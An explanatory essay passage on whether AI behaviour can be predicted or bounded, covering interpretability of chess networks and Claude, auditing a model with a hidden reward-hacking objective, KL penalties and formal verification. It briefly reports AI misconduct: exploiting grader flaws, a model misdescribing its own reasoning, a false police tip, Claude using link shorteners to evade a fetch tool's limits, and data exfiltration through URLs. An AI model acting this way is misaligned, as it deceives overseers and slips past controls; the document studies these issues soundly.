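Probes can also find only the concepts that people look for. Some concepts on the researchers' list, especially ones about pawns, were hard or impossible to read at any layer. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its playing strength.

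### Finding ideas that have no name

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have, so they started from AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels. They treated a concept as a direction, a list of weights like the ones in a probe. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept.

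AlphaZero's search leaves behind the line of play it judged best and others it judged worse. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations in the chosen line and z⁻ for those at the same point in a rejected one. Suppose a network has only three activations, which are (3, 1, 2) in the chosen line and (1, 4, 2) in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the chosen line a score of 3 and the rejected line a score of 1, so it might represent something AlphaZero was aiming for. Many other directions would also fit. The researchers preferred those with small weights, most of them zero, because they wanted each concept to contain as little irrelevant information as possible.

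This produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues first removed any concept that they could not teach to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

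They then tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. The novelty score is

‖v − h‖² − ‖v − a‖²

where h is the closest match they could build from the human games and a is the closest from AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive however many patterns they allowed in the match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages. Surviving does not prove that no human player knew the idea, since it might simply have been rare in the human games they used.

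Finally, the researchers tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told the players what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
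| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from solving 25 per cent of the puzzles to solving 47 per cent. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so they got better at predicting what AlphaZero would do in positions like these. They still missed more than half of its moves, though they are among the best players in the world.

It is less clear whether they learned the particular concepts. All four studied puzzles on the same concepts that the final test covered, so a higher score could come from learning a concept or from getting used to AlphaZero's strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the result a proof of concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

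Such a concept is hard to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the shelter of Black's king, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Because of that pawn move, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a different attack with different pieces. The researchers can measure the direction that connects the two puzzles, but they admit that it is not obvious exactly what the puzzles have in common.

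### Changing the numbers to test a cause

Researchers can test whether a network uses some piece of information by changing the activations that seem to carry it and checking whether the output changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* with Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. They studied Leela's network without the program's search. Even without search, the network plays well enough for a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. They wanted to know whether it looks ahead within a single calculation or relies on patterns in the current position.

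In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela finds the knight move. If it found this move by looking ahead, its activations should already contain information about the rook move. Leela has a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could check whether the ones for h4 affected its choice.

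The researchers used a technique called activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, which would probably miss the tactical point. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If this made Leela much less likely to choose the right move, Leela had needed the information on that square.

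The researchers did this for about 22,500 puzzles. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the square where the first move lands or the altered square also had a large effect, as expected. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

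Jenner and colleagues also found that one number in Leela, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, controls how much information passes from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least equivalent to cutting the probability Leela gave the correct move from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe could read the later move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy of the network.

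This is good evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in some difficult positions, but it does not show how often, because the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only ones that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. It also found that this behavior depends heavily on the position.

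Similar experiments could help explain AlphaGo's move 37. Someone with the original program could switch off its value network or its rollouts and see whether it still chose the move.

### Right answers that the network discards

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many cases where Leela had found a checkmate but did not play it. A person who knew only that Leela looks ahead might have predicted these moves wrongly. The researchers applied the network's final step, which turns activations into move probabilities, to the activations from each layer. This shows which move Leela would choose if the calculation stopped at that layer.

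In some puzzles, the right move had the highest probability partway through the network, but a different move had the highest by the end. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them, using much the same criteria they had used to find 23,601 solved puzzles. In almost half of the forgotten ones, the winning line ended in checkmate.

The look-ahead still seemed to be working. Patching gave similar results to those for solved puzzles, and a probe could read the player's following move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent when the puzzle was solved. But 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a preference for safe play that outweighed the result of looking ahead.

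They tested this by finding a direction in the activations that made Leela choose moves that reduced the opponent's threats, then shifting the activations the opposite way. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. The preference for safety was therefore a large part of the cause, though the researchers do not know exactly how the network implements it.

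Leela's network is trained to match the results of a search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93 per cent of its visits, so matching it would not have produced these mistakes. The researchers suggest that caution works well in most of the positions Leela trained on and carries over to rare positions where it works badly. Given enough search, the complete program also finds the right moves.

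Finding a mechanism in a network is therefore not enough to predict the network's output, because another mechanism may override the first. The forgotten puzzles are another reason not to assume that a system that fails a task lacks the ability to do it, since Leela had found each solution but played a different move.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models are harder to examine than chess networks because they deal with far more subjects, and a single activation may be involved in many unrelated ones. To deal with this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built an approximate copy of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million features replace some of the model's internal parts. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers, who work at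 Anthropic, can trace which features contributed to a particular word. They then strengthen or suppress those features in the original model to check whether the explanation holds there too.

In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. A model that produces one word at a time could have waited until the end of the line to find a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

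They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. The rest of the line usually changed so that the new ending made sense. In the carrot couplet, changing features in this way had an effect only at the line break.

Someone with access to these features could therefore have predicted how the line would end before the model started writing it, although this is only a few words in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan or their copy missed some of the features. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning mechanisms in other language models that resemble the ones in Claude.

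Looking inside a model can also show that its explanation of its own work is wrong. When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude clearly described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but it had not used that method.

### Looking for a hidden objective

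Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that had acquired a hidden objective in training. The model had learned about supposed flaws in automated graders called reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and had learned to exploit them. It even exploited some flaws that its training had never directly rewarded it for exploiting.

The researchers found that features connected with these flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, although they had expected them to be active only when a flaw was relevant. In one conversation, the model abruptly changed the subject to encourage the user to vote or call the emergency services. When the researchers suppressed the features, it mentioned the emergency services in 3 of 50 attempts and voting in none.

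This suggests how an investigator might discover a kind of behaviour before seeing it. If features about flaws in reward models were active in an unrelated conversation, that would be suspicious even if the model's answer looked normal. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew what the model had learned to do, which made the features much easier to recognise. A fairer test would be a blind audit, in which the investigators don't know the model's objective or how the model acquired it.

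Even with that knowledge, the features explained only part of the behaviour. When asked for the best ingredient to add to soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features changed its answer to "vegetables", but most of the influence towards chocolate came from ordinary features about cooking. Training seems to have given the model both a general tendency to exploit reward models and a separate habit of recommending chocolate. An investigator who found one could easily have missed the other.

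### What it means to find nothing

There is no reliable figure for how much of a large model's activity researchers can explain. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method uses a copy of the model that does not reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers cannot interpret the difference. One major part of the model moves information between words, and the method does not explain how that information is selected.

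The chess research has similar gaps. McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to divide AlphaZero's activations into patterns without using human concepts. Most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

This makes a clean result hard to interpret. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous objective. Their method would find such an objective a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the objective is

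(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90)

or about 7.7 per cent, so the search has told them little. If their method found such objectives 95 per cent of the time, the same clean result would lower the chance to about 0.6 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rate for objectives that developers did not deliberately plant. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem, this should reduce concern about a model only very modestly, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed it.

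Investigators also have to choose which inputs to examine. Each set of activations comes from one input, and the system may use different mechanisms on another. Before the ring attacks, someone could have studied KataGo's activations in thousands of ordinary games without recording what the network did when an opponent surrounded a ring.

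## Can behaviour be kept within limits without being predicted?

Hardly anyone watching the second game in Seoul expected AlphaGo's move 37, but they could be sure that it would play a legal move, because its search considered only legal moves. They didn't need to understand its networks to know this. Similarly, Brown and Sandholm's limit on a poker program's average losses holds whether or not anyone can predict its bets.

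### When the list of allowed actions is too long

A limit like this works well in Go because a programmer can list every legal move in any position, and a move changes nothing except the board. An AI agent that writes text, runs code or uses the web is much harder to limit this way.

A language model also picks from a fixed list, which might contain 100,000 tokens, and a programmer could block any of them. But a single token is rarely harmful, and a list of that size allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of just 20 tokens, so nobody can sort them all into allowed and forbidden. The effect of a message also depends on who reads it and in what context, so the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would have been harmless in a crime novel.

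Permission to run code is wider still, because it covers anything that any program could do on that machine. Programmers may know what every instruction does without foreseeing what a combination of them will do, much as OpenAI's researchers knew the rules of hide-and-seek but did not foresee box surfing. (No general test can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, though people can still analyse particular programs.)

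An agent that is only allowed to read web pages can still send out private information, because it opens a page by sending an address to another computer, and the address can contain that information. Limiting the addresses an agent may open can also fail to limit the pages it reaches. Claude models, for example, used link-shortening services to get past the restrictions of a page-fetching tool.

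Limits on actions are still useful because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a system's effects depend partly on which actions people permit it to take. An agent with no network connection can't submit a form to the police, whatever it learned in training. If a shop lets an agent make at most 20 payments a day of at most $100 each, the agent can't spend more than $2,000 a day. The shop needs both limits, because many small payments can add up to a large one. It also has to check that the limits are switched on. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, people believed that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake.

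### A penalty for unusual behaviour

When developers can't list the forbidden actions, they can make unusual ones less likely. They keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. Facebook's researchers had a similar aim when they regularly updated their bargaining bot on human dialogues. Training then tries to maximise

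Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

where π(a) is the new policy's probability for action a, π_ref(a) is the reference policy's, and r(a) is the reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This happens when r(a) − β · log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) is the same for every action, which means that π(a) is proportional to

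π_ref(a) · exp( r(a) / β )

Meta's Diplomacy program Diplodocus used the same formula to balance good moves against human-like ones.

Suppose there are only two actions, an ordinary one and an unusual one that the reference policy chooses once in 10,000 times. For the two to become equally likely, exp(advantage/β) must be about 10,000, so the unusual action must earn about 9.2β more reward than the ordinary one.

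| Extra reward for the unusual action | Its probability under the best policy |
|---|---|
| −5β | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5β | 1.5% |
| 9.2β | 50% |
| 15β | 99.7% |

The probability never reaches zero. Even an action that earns 5β less than the ordinary one would occur about 670 times in a billion uses. A small average penalty does not rule out rare surprises, because a policy that raises a one-in-a-million action to 1 per cent of uses incurs a penalty of only about 0.08β.

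The penalty also holds back good surprises, because the formula doesn't measure whether people would welcome an action. Suppose developers train a Go program with this penalty, using a network that imitates human players as the reference. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so a move that raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent is worth an extra 0.1. If people would play that move once in 10,000 times, the program can become as likely to play it as a move people almost always choose only if β is about 0.011 or less. With β above 0.22, the rare move would remain less likely even if it turned a certain loss into a certain win. AlphaGo could play move 37 because it used human habits only to guide its search, and their influence faded as the search gathered evidence.

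The penalty also does not discourage bad behaviour that the reference policy already has. Cicero's excuse about being on the phone with its girlfriend probably came from imitating human players, and a penalty for straying from human messages would have helped preserve it.

### Checking an answer instead of predicting it

People can also let a system find its own solution and then check the result. This works best when checking is much easier than finding the solution, as with computer-checked proofs. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify. In 2026 Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote a version that a computer could check. That version contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

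Nobody needed to predict those theorems. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid step.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that translated a deliberately false claim into formal language. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. But the system added the condition that x is a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Because the "if" part could never be true, the formal statement was provable even though the original claim was false.

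This mistake is common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level statements passed the computer's basic checks, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the originals. They also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement, which would be a form of reward hacking. Fermat's theorem is easy to protect against this because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians can read it.

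### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

The same checkers can verify software. Formal verification means proving that a program has an exactly stated property for every input in a given range. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem.

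The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude had to prove that 239 of these programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. An input of that size contains about half a billion bits, so no one could test every possibility. Claude found and patched bugs along the way, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

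EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only particular ways of using the libraries and don't establish that the rest of the code is free of bugs. They also assume that each program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), that most people run these libraries on other kinds of processor.

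Leip's own team proved a security property of a program for x86 processors, which are much more common. The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor matches the one in the team's test system and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It also doesn't rule out the program crashing while starting up.

In November, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described AI agents that proved more ambitious properties, about the security of code from the messaging app Signal, including that its initial exchange of keys stays secret. The agents' proof has about 6.5 million lines, but to trust it, people have to review only the roughly 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small program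 for one-to-one messaging, rather than all of Signal's library.

Customers can easily assume that "verified" guarantees more than it does. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that verification firms should be precise about their guarantees and resist the temptation to simplify. The company also began rewriting its documentation.

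### Why "never deceives" is harder to state

A memory error has an exact definition. Suppose a program has permission to use a block of n bytes starting at address s. Every address a that it uses must then satisfy

s ≤ a < s + n

If the block has 16 bytes and starts at address 1,000, the program may use address 1,015 but not 1,016. A proof has to show that no input can lead the program to break this rule, which involves only numbers inside the machine.

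Deception involves things outside the machine, such as what is true and what the listener believes. People don't agree on how to define it. Even if they did, they would need to describe the listener's beliefs mathematically before a computer could check a proof about them.

Developers could prove something narrower, such as that a travel program only gives departure times that match the official timetable. That would be useful, but the program could still mislead a passenger by not mentioning that a bus has replaced the train. Cicero's filter created a similar problem when it removed true messages that would have hurt Cicero's position.

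Ordinary software has a milder version of this difficulty. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. An online shop might accept the same discount code twice without a crash or memory error. Once someone notices the missing rule, a programmer can write it down and try to prove that the program follows it, but nobody has yet managed this for deception in general.

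### Proofs about neural networks

The software proofs concern code that people can read line by line. Researchers are also trying to prove properties of neural networks, but the first obstacle is often deciding what to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that if people could define the correct output precisely, they probably wouldn't need a neural network. But they can define some other properties they want, such as fairness in lending.

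The most widely studied property is local robustness. A network that classifies a picture correctly should give the same answer for every picture that differs from the original by at most a small amount ε in each pixel. To prove this, a program calculates the range of values that each part of the network could produce across all these pictures.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of a network that stays within a limit when a simple method can't prove it. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results. The answer is 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only ranges finds that both intermediate results lie between −2 and 2, so it concludes that their sum lies between −4 and 4. It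 therefore can't prove that the answer stays below 3, although it always does.

The method is still safe to use because it never approves a false property, though it fails to approve some true ones. Better methods track how the intermediate results depend on the inputs, or divide the problem into smaller cases. But in many networks, each unit either passes on a number or outputs zero, and every unit that could do either may double the number of cases. With 100 such units, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

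The networks in an annual verification competition give an idea of the sizes involved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 problems, which research groups and companies proposed and which involved networks such as these.

| Network | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
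| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million |

A place on this list doesn't mean that anyone proved the property. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so giving no answer made sense when a program's result was uncertain.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for one of the larger image classifiers from the 2024 competition. They also calculated ranges for a network with about a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer, and they built it to measure memory use.

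Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are especially difficult to verify. The researchers who proposed the two transformers in the competition deliberately made them shallow and narrow. These networks classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and each proof had to cover changes of just one step out of 255 in each pixel's colour values. The language model PaLM, with 540 billion weights, is about seven million times as large. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes its aim as moving "towards" the verification of large language models.

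A limit has to be stated exactly before anyone can prove that a system will keep to it. The rule that KataGo never turns a winning position into a losing one could be stated exactly, but the proof would have to cover an enormous number of positions. Nobody has an exact statement of "never deceives", so faster computers alone would not make a proof possible.

### Guarantees first, or test and correct?

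Aguirre argues that the most capable and dangerous AI systems should need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops or deploys them, with lighter rules for weaker or more specialised systems. He asks how people could control something they "can neither understand nor predict". AlphaGo is a partial answer, since people could keep its moves legal without predicting them. This was possible only because the rule for legal moves was exact and the program enforced it.

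The case for guarantees is strongest when failures are rare or someone is searching for them, because testing is weak evidence in both situations. If a developer runs 30,000 tests, chosen at random from the situations the system will meet, and sees no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. That still allows up to 100,000 failures over a billion uses. The calculation also doesn't apply if someone is searching for failures, as the researchers who beat KataGo were. Leip makes a similar argument about ordinary software, where people need stronger evidence than "our method failed to find a bug".

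People who prefer testing, gradual release and correction can reply that nobody knows how to provide the most important guarantees. A law requiring proof that a chatbot never deceives would in effect ban chatbots, including ones that do far more good than harm. Supporters of testing can also point out that a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state, while real use can reveal problems nobody imagined.

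Gradual release can limit the damage from such problems. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses. A trial of 10,000 uses has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a trial of a million should produce about ten failures. If the developers notice and fix the problem at that stage, they avoid most of the 10,000 failures otherwise expected in a billion uses.

This approach works only if people notice the early failures, can repair the system, and can tolerate the harm already done. The record on the first two is mixed. DeepMind corrected AlphaGo's error against Lee Sedol within months, but KataGo's defenders kept losing to new versions of the ring attack. Anthropic took nearly twelve weeks to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people can recognise a dangerous process and "act while effective intervention remains possible".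 If the first serious failure could be irreversible, planning to learn from failures does not protect against it.

Developers could use limits that are proven to hold for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or moving money, and rely on testing and correction for the rest. Tolmach and Klaus describe seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a proof that its 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification says. If a specification like that prevents a program from changing certain files, the guarantee holds even when the program is an AI agent whose behaviour nobody can predict.

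That combination seems better than either approach alone, but it requires someone to decide in advance which actions are hard to undo. This is fairly easy for a bank transfer but much harder for an email, because an agent may send thousands of harmless emails before it sends one that persuades someone to transfer money.
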